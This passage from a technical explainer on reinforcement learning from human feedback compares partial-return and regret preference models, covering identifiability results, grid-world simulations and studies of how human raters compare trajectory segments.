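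As a partial fix, Knox and colleagues propose setting the reward after a task ends to zero and including segments in which the task ends before the segment does. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts one step from the goal. In one two-step segment, the agent reaches the goal on its first step, for a score of −1. In the other, it doesn't reach the goal, for a score of −2. The model now gives a 73% probability that the rater prefers the first segment. If each step had a reward of +1, the scores would be 1 and 2 and the probability would be 27%, so the rater's answers can distinguish the two reward functions.

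When Knox and colleagues left these segments out of a dataset of human preferences, the reward function fitted with partial return led to a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the same problem after training people to judge by partial return. People's answers fitted the model better, but the learned reward functions often performed badly. Adding 50 simulated answers, all about pairs in which only one segment reached the goal early, improved the results at every dataset size. So even when raters follow the assumed model closely, the program can learn the wrong behavior because of which pairs the raters were shown.

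The fix assumes that raters also treat the time after a task ends as worth nothing, which isn't true if finishing early frees the agent for other useful work. Nothing in the preferences supports this assumption.

It also reconciles this failure with Skalse and colleagues' theorem that unlimited comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. Their result allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. Adding *c* to every reward changes the single step's score by *c* and leaves the empty segment's at zero, so the rater's choices change. Skalse and colleagues also set the reward to zero in every state where the task has ended. Standard RLHF compares clips of equal length, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

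The most common defense is to make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. If every episode lasts ten steps, adding a constant *c* to the reward at each step adds 10 · *c* to every episode's total and can't change which policy is best. But researchers must then decide what happens when the agent reaches the goal after three steps. If it stays there for the other seven steps without penalty, going to the goal is still worthwhile. If the program puts it back at the start and keeps subtracting 1 per step, every episode totals −10 and reaching the goal no longer matters. Knox and colleagues therefore advise researchers who fix the length of episodes to explain how that choice affects the optimal policy. Fixing the length also doesn't solve the problem with the gamble between 11 and −10, where every episode already lasts one step.

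### One-step segments and the discount factor

The third failure is that preferences between one-step segments can't be used to infer the rater's discount factor γ, which determines how much an agent should give up now for a reward later. The discounted partial return of a one-step segment is γ⁰ · r₀ = r₀ whatever the value of γ, so the predicted preferences are the same for every discount factor.

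The discount factor γ can determine which policy is best. Suppose an agent can collect either a reward of 1 now and nothing on the next step, or nothing now and 2 on the next step. The first option is worth 1 and the second 2γ, so waiting is better only if γ is above 0.5. Comparisons of single steps can establish that the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but not whether the agent should wait. Comparisons of two-step segments can establish this too, because the probability that the rater prefers waiting depends on γ. Under the model, it is 69% if γ is 0.9 and 40% if γ is 0.3.

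This failure is less serious than the other two if the designer knows the right discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues assume. But nobody can observe a rater's discount factor, and Knox and colleagues add that people may not have one, because research in psychology and economics has found that they don't usually discount the future at a constant rate. One-step segments matter mainly because language-model training often uses them.

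### When partial return is enough

Under some conditions partial return and regret predict exactly the same preferences, and then it makes no difference which of the two a program assumes. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is the best total available from its first state minus the best total still achievable once the agent has carried out the segment:

regret(A) = V*(start of A) − [S(A) + V*(end of A)].

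Since lower regret is better, the regret model replaces the difference in scores with regret(B) − regret(A), which equals

S(A) − S(B) + [V*(end of A) − V*(end of B)] − [V*(start of A) − V*(start of B)].

If both segments run until the task ends, their final states have zero value, so the first bracket is zero. If they also start in the same state, the second bracket is zero too, leaving only the difference in partial return. The two models therefore agree when both conditions hold and transitions are deterministic.

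Suppose two complete routes in the grid start three steps from the goal. The direct route scores −3, and a route that begins with a step in the wrong direction scores −5. Their regrets are 0 and 2. The routes therefore differ by 2 in both score and regret, so both models give an 88% probability that the rater prefers the direct route.

Partial return can mislead if any of these conditions fails. The original two-step segments start in the same place, but one stops one step from the goal and the other stops five steps from it, and partial return leaves out this difference of 4. If two complete routes start in different places, partial return favors the one that starts closer to the goal. A direct route from one step away scores −1 and a direct route from five steps away scores −5, so the model gives a 98% probability that the first is preferred, although the agent acted optimally in both.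 When outcomes depend on chance, as with the lottery ticket, partial return gives the agent credit for luck.

The formula also shows that the conditions are slightly stricter than necessary. Segments can stop before the task ends if their final states are equally valuable, and they can start in different states if those states are equally valuable. A designer who doesn't yet know the reward function can't check whether states are equally valuable, but can see whether two segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

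Under the three conditions, even error-free preferences are enough to find an optimal policy from the shared starting state. The rater ranks the best complete trajectory first. With no chance involved, the agent only has to repeat that trajectory, so it doesn't need to know the sizes of the rewards.

This is an argument for showing raters whole trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model with summed reward but applies it to preferences over complete trajectories, to reduce problems from a wrong preference model. This removes the influence of unseen continuations, but the trajectories may still start in different states, and luck still affects them.

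Longer segments can also help, even when they don't cover a whole trajectory. In simulations on 30 grids, Knox and colleagues varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps, with raters who followed the model being tested. Learning with partial return tended to improve as segments became longer, most clearly when the raters made no errors. With error-free raters and 20-step segments, partial return did about as well as regret. But a single answer about a long segment gives little information about which of its steps were good or bad.

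The other main defense of partial return is its simplicity. To score a segment, the program only has to add up its current reward estimates. To compute regret, it also needs the value of behaving optimally under those estimates, and that value changes whenever the estimates do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that learning with regret was slower in their experiments and that the necessary approximations may be difficult in complex tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also find partial return appealing because it is simpler to learn with and much existing research builds on it. These are good reasons to use partial return where its predictions match those of regret, but they are not evidence that it describes how raters judge a two-second clip.

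## Scoring a segment by its shortfall from the best behavior (regret)

Partial return measures what an agent collects during a clip. **Regret** measures how much the agent loses by not acting as well as it could have. Knox and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a replacement for partial return and left the rest of the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. Because lower regret is better, the model subtracts the regret of A from that of B:

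P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))].

### Regret when actions have certain outcomes

Before a step, the best total the agent can still achieve is V*(s₀). After the step it has received r₀ and can still achieve V*(s₁). The regret of the step is the difference:

V*(s₀) − [r₀ + V*(s₁)].

The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For two steps, the value of the middle state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

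[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁) − V*(s₂).

The same happens in longer segments, so regret depends only on the values of the first and last states and the rewards along the way.

In the grid example, the segment that leads away from the goal starts at a value of −3, collects −2 and ends at a value of −5, so its regret is −3 + 2 + 5 = 4. The segment toward the goal ends at a value of −1, so its regret is −3 + 2 + 1 = 0. The difference of 4 gives the 98% preference for the segment toward the goal.

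Regret also handles the two clips of the speeding car. The first car could still have turned away when its clip began, so its starting value is 0. By the end, a crash worth −50 is unavoidable, which gives a regret of 50. The second car gets a scrape, which is the best outcome possible from where it starts, so its regret is 0. If the first clip runs one step longer and includes the crash, its regret is still 50, so the prediction no longer depends on whether the clip stops just before or just after the impact.

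Scoring by regret instead of reward matters most in tasks where the reward comes at the end. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from a simulated robot task of picking an object out of a bin. The reward came mainly on completion, while regret was spread more evenly over the attempt. A clip from the middle of the task can therefore be informative even though nothing in it earns a reward.

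### Removing luck

The formula above gives wrong scores when outcomes depend on chance. In the lottery example, where a ticket costs 2, the best policy is not to buy, so the starting value is 0. A buyer who wins comes out 998 ahead, which gives a regret of −998, so the formula scores a bad decision far better than the best one.

Knox and colleagues correct this by measuring the luck in each step. Luck is what the step actually brought minus what the action was worth on average:

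luck = [r₀ + V*(s₁)] − Q*(s₀, a₀).

Buying a ticket is worth −1 on average. The winner's luck is 998 − (−1) = 999, and the loser's is −2 − (−1) = −1. Adding luck to the first formula gives the winner a regret of −998 + 999 = 1 and the loser a regret of 2 − 1 = 1. Both made the same decision and now have the same regret, the average loss on a ticket. The model predicts that a rater prefers the clip without a purchase 73% of the time, whether or not the ticket wins.

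In the sum, the actual reward and the value of the next state cancel. What remains is V* − Q*, which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed:

regret(A) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ).

A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret if any action is not.

With discounting, the regret of step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ. The regret of a single step depends on γ, unlike its partial return, because V* and Q* depend on γ. Suppose again that an agent can have 1 now or wait and have 2 on the next step. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8, so taking the 1 has a regret of 0.8. At γ = 0.3, waiting is worth 0.6, so waiting has a regret of 0.4. Raters who judge by regret would therefore reveal which choice is right even if they saw only the first step.

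### Why regret identifies the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable, meaning that unlimited preferences that follow the model are enough to determine the optimal policies. The theorem covers any rater who picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time and splits ties evenly, including one who never errs, so the choice probabilities don't have to follow a logistic curve.

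1. The dataset contains every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often. The program searches every combination of reward function and discount factor, so the best fit reproduces the true choice probability for every pair.
2. The segment that raters choose more than half the time has the lower regret. The probabilities therefore rank all segments by regret, and the fitted reward function must produce the same ranking as the true one.
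3. Regret is never below zero, and only optimal segments reach zero. Every state has at least one optimal action, so such segments exist under any reward function. The top group in the ranking is therefore exactly the set of optimal segments, and this set is the same for the fitted and the true reward function.
4. Every action in an optimal segment is optimal, and every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments. A policy is optimal exactly when it takes only such actions, so both reward functions have the same optimal policies.

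Partial return fails at the third step because it ranks segments by the reward they contain, and the segments with the most reward are not necessarily the ones in which the agent acted best.

The gamble between a win and a loss of 10 shows the difference. If a win is worth 11, gambling is optimal, so the clips of a win and of a loss both have a regret of 0 and the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. If a win is worth 9, the safe clip has a regret of 0 and the other two have 0.5. An error-free rater therefore gives opposite answers in the two cases. Adding a constant to every reward can now change raters' answers too. In the grid, with an extra 2 per step, stepping onto the goal becomes a mistake because it ends a stream of positive rewards, so raters would judge that step differently.

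Regret-based comparisons can identify the optimal policies without identifying the reward. Take the alternative grid reward of 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. Under both this and the true reward, a step toward the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2, so no regret-based comparison can separate them. This is harmless in the original grid, where both rewards have the same optimal policies. But suppose someone later adds an exit next to the starting square, with a reward of −2 for taking it. Under the true reward, the agent should take the exit, because walking to the goal earns a total of −3. Under the alternative, the walk earns 0, so the agent should ignore the exit.

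The premises are also hard to meet. Even a 10-by-10 grid has nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments, while real projects collect a few thousand answers. Many segments come from a policy that is still poor. If no optimal action from some state appears in the data, the top of the ranking shows only the least bad action that does. The first step also assumes that the program can search all reward functions and compute regret exactly, which is rarely possible. The second step assumes that raters favor the lower-regret segment in every pair. If most people mistake an excellent move for a blunder, the agent will learn to avoid it even with unlimited data.

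### Computing regret during training

Computing regret requires V* and Q* under the current reward estimates, which means working out the best behavior in the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues trained with regret for 5,000 passes over the data, so calculating it exactly would have meant solving the task thousands of times.

They avoid this with **successor features**, an existing technique for evaluating a policy under many reward functions at once. It assumes that a step's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the step crosses brick or collects a coin, with unknown weights. For a fixed policy, the program calculates once how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter from each state onward. Multiplying these totals by any set of weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under that reward function, with no further planning.

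Suppose the program has stored two policies that reach the goal from the same square. One crosses 2 brick squares and the other crosses 5 squares of ordinary road. If the current estimates are −2 for brick and −1 for road, the policies have values of −4 and −5. The program uses the higher value, −4, as its estimate of V*. If an update lowers the brick estimate to −3, the values become −6 and −5, and the estimate of V* becomes −5. The program estimates Q* in the same way. In practice, it replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favors the best policy, because training by gradient descent needs a smooth function.

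No stored policy can beat the optimal one, so the estimate of V* is never too high, but it is too low wherever the stored set lacks a good policy. The estimate of Q* can be too low for the same reason. Since regret is the difference between V* and Q*, its estimate can be too high or too low.

To build the set, Knox and colleagues drew random feature weights, found the best policy for each draw and kept each new policy, stopping when 300 draws in a row produced none. They deleted any policy that matched the optimal one for the true reward, since a real project would not have it. This left about 70 reward functions for their main delivery task.

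The task had only six reward features, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the features and policies may be hard in complex domains. Training was also unstable. The loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss. They are optimistic that the method can scale because inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, started with the same problem of having to solve a task inside the training loop and has made much progress on it.

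A program can avoid computing a value function for every candidate reward by fitting the optimal advantages directly to the raters' answers, since a segment's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The agent then takes the action with the highest advantage in each state. Contrastive preference learning uses the same idea to train a policy without a reward function. However, neither method gives the designer a reward function to inspect or reuse in a different task.

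### A test on 100 grid tasks

The identifiability theorem concerns unlimited data. To see what happens with limited data, Knox and colleagues generated 100 variants of the delivery game, on grids from 3 by 5 to 15 by 10 squares. The variants differed in their obstacles and rewards, and all actions had deterministic outcomes. Each segment began in a random state and contained three random actions.

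For each task, two simulated raters labeled the same pairs, one following the regret model and the other the partial return model. The program then learned from each rater's labels using the model that rater followed. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 100, in which the resulting policy was near-optimal (above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is optimal).

| Comparisons per task | Regret | Partial return | Only regret succeeded | Only partial return succeeded |
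|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 18 | 8 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 14 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 8 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 8 | 3 |

Regret outperformed partial return at every dataset size, whether or not the simulated raters made errors. The difference in average performance was statistically significant in 12 of 14 tests, and the two exceptions both had only three comparisons per task. The advantage was moderate, since partial return still succeeded in at least nine tasks out of ten with 1,000 comparisons or more. One probable reason for the gap is that many random segments in these grids have the same partial return but different regrets, so comparing them by partial return gives no information.

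As with the human answers, leaving out segments that end early worsened the partial return model's results but did not appear to change the regret model's.

Each model learned from a rater whose answers fit it, so the test shows which kind of answer would be more useful if people gave it, not which kind they give. Knox and colleagues also tried the mismatched combinations. A program that assumed partial return but learned from answers based on regret did better than one that assumed regret but learned from answers based on partial return. They conclude that learning with regret may be more sensitive to raters who depart from the model. This does not worry them, because people in their study did not seem to judge by partial return, but choosing regret therefore depends on evidence about real raters.

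### What raters have to recognize

To judge by regret, a rater has to know what the best behavior would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible in areas where the rater has little expertise. They compare it to a common assumption in learning from demonstrations, that people can perform a task almost optimally. The assumption about regret is somewhat weaker, since someone can spot a wasted move in a game they play badly.

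*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends the assumption on other grounds, arguing that feedback is by nature counterfactual because people judge a choice against alternatives they imagine. That is a reason to include alternatives in the score, but the alternatives a person imagines may fall well short of the best ones.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that the rater may not know the optimal policy, in which case the regret model relies on a quantity the rater can't estimate. They instead assume that the rater adds up the reward in the clip and extrapolates how the agent will do if it keeps behaving the same way. For example, someone watching a robot limp toward a door can guess when it will arrive without knowing how fast such a robot could walk. This score is related to bootstrapped return.

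The rater has less to judge when the two segments start in the same state and outcomes are certain, because the value of the starting state then cancels out. The rater only has to weigh the rewards in each segment and how good its final state is. When the segments start in different states, the rater also has to judge how well the agent could have done from each start.

Cho and colleagues raise a different objection, about the agent's behavior after the clip. The optimal advantage measures how much return one action loses, assuming everything afterward is optimal. They argue that regret in the usual sense compares the best possible result with what the agent's actual policy will achieve, so Q* should be replaced with the action value of that policy. Suppose an agent three steps from the goal takes one step toward it but, following its policy, then wanders and needs six more. The step has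 a regret of 0 by Knox and colleagues' definition, but 7 − 3 = 4 by Cho and colleagues' definition.

The difference matters when a dataset mixes clips from good and bad policies. A program that assumes an optimal agent produced every clip can wrongly attribute the effects of bad behavior to bad luck. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it. Whether this describes raters better depends on what the raters know about the agent. A rater who sees only one good step can't tell that the agent is about to wander, so for such clips the definition based on visible actions seems more realistic.

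### Judging decisions or outcomes

The corrected version of regret treats a winning lottery ticket as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do. For raters who judge outcomes but still care about where a segment starts and ends, the uncorrected formula fits better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate preference model and call its score the **change in expected return**:

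change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start).

When each action has only one possible outcome, this is regret with its sign reversed, and the two models make the same predictions, but they differ when outcomes are random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery game in which a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel chosen at random.

Suppose an agent is four steps from the goal, and each step has a reward of −1. It can walk, or it can step into a tunnel that comes out either one or eleven steps from the goal, with equal probability. The tunnel has an expected return of −1 − (1 + 11)/2 = −7, compared with −4 for walking, so entering it is a mistake with a regret of 3.

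| One-step clip | Change in expected return | Regret | Preferred to walking, by change in expected return | Preferred to walking, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks toward the goal | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Enters the tunnel, comes out near the goal | +2 | 3 | 88% | 5% |
| Enters the tunnel, comes out far away | −8 | 3 | 0.03% | 5% |

The tunnel's two outcomes average −3, which is the negative of the regret. Luck averages out in the scores over many clips, but any single answer reflects what happened to the agent in that clip.

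The first failure of partial return also occurs when error-free raters judge by change in expected return. In the gamble, every clip starts in the same state and ends the task, so change in expected return ranks the clips as partial return does, and the rankings don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. In tasks that involve chance, the theorem about regret therefore holds only if raters judge decisions.

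Asking raters to judge by regret may not be enough to make them do so. In a small study with tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some raters which path "reflects better decision-making". Their answers moved toward the regret model, but the change was not statistically significant. Raters also need information that the clip does not contain. To see that the lucky trip through the tunnel was a mistake, a rater has to know where else the tunnel could have led, and how often.

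## Experiments on how people compare segments

Partial return and regret favor different segments in many pairs, so researchers can test the two models by showing people such pairs. Researchers need the reward function to calculate either score, so Knox and colleagues taught people the reward function of a game and then asked them to compare segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same game to test whether a display, training or a different question can change which score people's answers follow.

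### The delivery game

In the game, a van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 map. Each move gives a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place, but driving over one at best brings the reward for that move to 0. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the game.

Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that raters recognize optimal behavior.

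The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In the instructions, they stated every reward as a dollar amount and told people to earn as much as possible. People practiced on maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two rounds on the map used in the study. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

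The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor scores on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 preferences. Both models predict that people will avoid sheep, so these exclusions do not obviously favor either model, but the results describe only the third or so of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

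The first 1,437 preferences came from pairs covering a wide range of differences in reward and position, including many pairs for which the two models predict opposite preferences. With these preferences alone, partial return led to the policy that scored −12.7, while regret led to a nearly perfect one that scored 0.999. The researchers then collected more preferences to improve the results for partial return. In these extra pairs, either only one segment ended the game or the two segments ended it at different steps. The results below use all 1,812 preferences.

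### Which score fits the answers better

If people judged segments by partial return, their choices would not depend on how good the van's final position was. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return.

The partial return model makes the same prediction for every pair in which one segment collects 1 less reward than the other. But people chose the lower-reward segment more often when it did more to improve the van's position, measured by the change in state value, V*(end) − V*(start). The rank correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was at least 0.3 both for these pairs and for pairs that differed by 2 (p < 0.0001 in both cases). No other difference in partial return had enough suitable pairs for the test.

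The researchers then compared the models by their cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. They fitted a scaling factor for each model, so that the unit of reward would not matter, and measured the loss on answers left out of the fitting. The last column below converts each loss into an average probability (the geometric mean, exp(−loss)).

| Model | Average loss | Average probability of the person's answer |
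|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Partial return, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The gap between 0.62 and 0.57 is an average over 1,812 answers, so even a gap this small makes the full set of answers about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under partial return. That number overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats all the answers as independent when each person gave about 36. The direction of the gap agrees with the correlation test, which also showed that people care about where the van ends up.

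The losses are less informative about how well regret describes people in absolute terms. Even a perfect model could not reach a loss of zero, because people disagree with one another and the formula has no term for ties, so every "same" answer adds at least 0.693. The model with fitted weights does show that regret leaves something out. Regret gives equal weight to the reward inside the segment, the end value and the start value, whereas the fitted weights were 1, 0.94 and 0.53. People seem to have allowed less than regret does for how good the van's starting position was.

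The size of the gap also depends on the choice of pairs. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which the models predict different preferences. If a program cut clips at random from an agent's behavior, the models' predictions might match more often, and the gap would be smaller.

Regret could fit people's answers better even if people don't calculate it, because someone who simply prefers the van heading for the destination would often give the same answers. Each move in this game also has only one possible outcome, so regret makes the same predictions as change in expected return, and the study cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

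### Learning a reward from people's answers

To see whether the better fit matters in practice, Knox and colleagues randomly split the preferences into training sets of equal size. They used each model to learn a reward function from each set, then measured how well the resulting policies performed under the reward they had taught people.

| Preferences per training set | Number of sets | Near-optimal policies | p-value for the difference in performance |
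|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |
| 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
| 91 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| 181 | 10 | Always, with both models | 0.028 |
| 362 | 5 | Always, with both models | 0.043 |
| 906 | 2 | Always, with both models | – |
| 1,812 | 1 | Always, with both models | – |

With 181 or more preferences, regret still usually gave slightly better policies, but partial return was good enough. In a game this simple, a project with several hundred comparisons would gain little from switching to regret if its raters saw pairs like the extra ones. Without those pairs, partial return failed even with more than a thousand preferences.

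The researchers also tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards. The partial return and regret models performed about equally well at four of the seven training-set sizes, and the regret model did better at the other three. With 91 or 362 preferences, the partial return model failed to produce a near-optimal policy about twice as often as the regret model.

The model with fitted weights predicted people's answers best, but the regret model produced policies that were as good or better at every training-set size. The regret model also matched or beat a model that adds the end value to partial return and ignores the start value.

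### Changing how people answer

Knox and colleagues looked for a model that fits people's answers, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make those answers fit a chosen model. The April 2026 version of the Hatgis-Kessell study reports five experiments, each with a control group that the researchers did not try to influence.

The table shows how often an error-free version of the target model correctly predicted people's answers, first in the control group and then in the influenced group. The "shift" column gives the result of a separate test of whether the influenced group's answers were more probable under the target model than the control group's. The last column compares the reward functions learned from the two groups' answers with the target model. The researchers judged this comparison from graphs, not with a statistical test.

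| What changed | Target model | People (influenced / control) | Correct predictions (control → influenced) | Shift toward target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the score | Partial return | 64 / 50 | 48.6% → 75.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Display of the score | Regret | 65 / 50 | 55.9% → 75.8% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | p < 0.01 | Worse |
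| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Not significant | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Not significant | Better |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Not significant | Better |
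| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

One experiment tested the effect of showing people a score for each segment. Three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each segment's partial return. Another saw the best total possible from the start, the best total still possible after the segment, and the difference between them, which is the regret but was labeled "opportunity cost". The control group saw no numbers. Both displays had a large effect, and the rewards learned from those groups led to near-optimal behavior more often than the control group's, except that with the largest training set partial return merely matched the control.

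The researchers present this experiment as a proof of concept, because in real RLHF nobody could display these numbers without already knowing the reward function. The three groups also judged different pairs of segments, which may explain part of the difference. In the training and question experiments, every group judged the same pairs.

**Training people.** In the next experiment, people learned to calculate a score and use it to compare segments. The partial return group learned the "score so far". The regret group learned the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both segments in a pair started on the same square, so the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret. People practiced on 18 pairs and received feedback on the last 12. They then judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. The question for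 the trained groups named the score they had learned, while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

Both groups' answers moved significantly toward the model they had been taught, but only regret training improved the learned reward. Partial return training probably didn't because most segments came from random moves, leaving too few pairs where only one van reached the destination early.

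The researchers could train people in the delivery game because they knew its rewards. For the method to be useful in a task with unknown rewards, the training would have to carry over. They therefore trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a game about a spaceship flying to Earth, which had different rewards.

Partial return training strongly affected people's answers in a second game, but regret training had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then the second game tired people out. The regret group rated their ability to work out the score they had learned at 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 in the partial return group. They also found it harder to concentrate, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult", which is weak evidence of exhaustion.

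The researchers also point out that the control group's answers already fitted regret well, which left less room for improvement. But by the measure in the table, regret correctly predicted only 73% of that group's answers, so there was still room to improve.

The simplest method was to change only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had voted on which wordings seemed most likely to work.

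The question about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly toward partial return, although the effect was about half as large as that of training. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

The last experiment repeated this in the version of the delivery game with random tunnels. The question for regret stayed the same, and the one for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved people toward the model it was meant to promote, but the question about which path to start with significantly moved them toward regret. A question can affect raters in unexpected ways, so researchers should test the wording before using it.

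### How much the small groups can show

Except in the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treated every answer as independent, so a group of ten provided close to 500 data points. But answers from the same person are related, and one person with an unusual habit could change a tenth of a group's data. The p-values are therefore too low.

This matters more for the question about immediate outcomes, where the increase was 10 percentage points and significant only at the 0.05 level, than for the larger effects of partial return training, which increased correct predictions by 22 points in one game and 26 in the other.

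The improvements in learned reward are even less certain. In three of the experiments' comparisons, the learned reward improved even though people's answers had not moved significantly toward the target model. If the answers did not come to fit the model better, the reward may have improved because the influenced group differed in some other way, or by chance. The researchers repeated the learning with ten random splits of the data, but each split reused the same few people's answers.

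Exclusions also differed between groups. In the first training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so they compared almost everyone who received regret training with the better half of the control group. In the question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people and stopped at nine per group because they ran out of time to find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the test.

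### Evidence from the control groups

The control groups provide further evidence about how people answer when nobody tries to influence them. In three of the experiments, the researchers report how well both partial return and regret predicted a control group's answers on pairs that every group judged:

| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
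| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Question | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

The regret model did better each time, by 13 to 15 percentage points. The participants came from a different recruitment website than those in the 2022 study, and one group judged a different game with different rewards. During practice, the screen showed participants their score so far, which is the partial return, so any accidental influence from the display should have favored the partial return model.

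The control group in the display experiment adds less evidence because its data may largely be the same as the 2022 study's, in which case their agreement is not a second confirmation. The control group had 50 people and 1,793 preferences, the 2022 study had 50 people and 1,812 preferences, and both used the same recruitment website and procedure.

In the three groups in the table, both segments of a pair started on the same square, so the value of the start canceled out. These results support the claim that people consider where a segment ends, but they cannot show whether people also account for where it starts. The only evidence of this is the fitted weight from 2022, which suggests that people do so only partly.

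### Fitting the model to people or people to the model

The two studies use preference models for different purposes. A descriptive model should predict how people answer without special instruction, so if people judge by regret, a program that learns from their answers should assume regret. A prescriptive model describes how researchers want people to answer, perhaps because it is easy to compute or has a mathematical guarantee. The researchers then design the training and the questions to bring people's answers closer to the model.

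Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for the prescriptive approach. First, people differ and are affected by factors that are hard to model, so any descriptive model will be inexact. Second, even a perfect descriptive model might be hard to learn from, in which case a project could do better by asking people for a kind of judgment that its program can use.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the objection that this distorts what people want by saying that they try to change only how people turn their underlying reward function into an answer, not the function itself. Suppose a household robot is rushing toward a vase and the clip ends just before the crash. A rater who hates broken vases might still say that the clip has good "immediate outcomes", because nothing has broken yet. If the program assumes partial return, it interprets this answer correctly and can learn about the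 vase from other clips that include the crash. If it assumes regret, which doesn't match the question, it wrongly treats the answer as evidence that rushing toward the vase was a good decision.

The reply is less convincing if people have no clear reward for each step. To judge the vase clip by its immediate outcome, a rater has to separate the harm of a broken vase from the danger of an approaching robot, but many people may just have a feeling about the whole scene. Asking them to ignore part of that feeling may produce answers that no longer reflect their values. The experiments cannot test this because all the participants had learned the same reward in dollars.

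They do hint that partial return goes against people's own judgment. After the first training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, compared with 4.8 and 6.6 in the spaceship experiment. People followed the partial return rule, but many evidently thought it often picked the wrong path.

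Every study influences how its raters compare segments, because it has to ask them some question. Christiano and colleagues had already told their raters in 2017 to judge only the events visible in a clip, which pushes people toward partial return. Researchers can therefore choose only which influence to use and whether the preference model they fit matches it.

The two methods that could work without a known reward are training people in another game and asking them a new question. Both shifted people's answers toward partial return, but neither significantly shifted them toward regret when the question was designed for regret. A project that wants to use regret may therefore have to rely mainly on people's existing tendency to judge by it.

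### From grid games to other tasks

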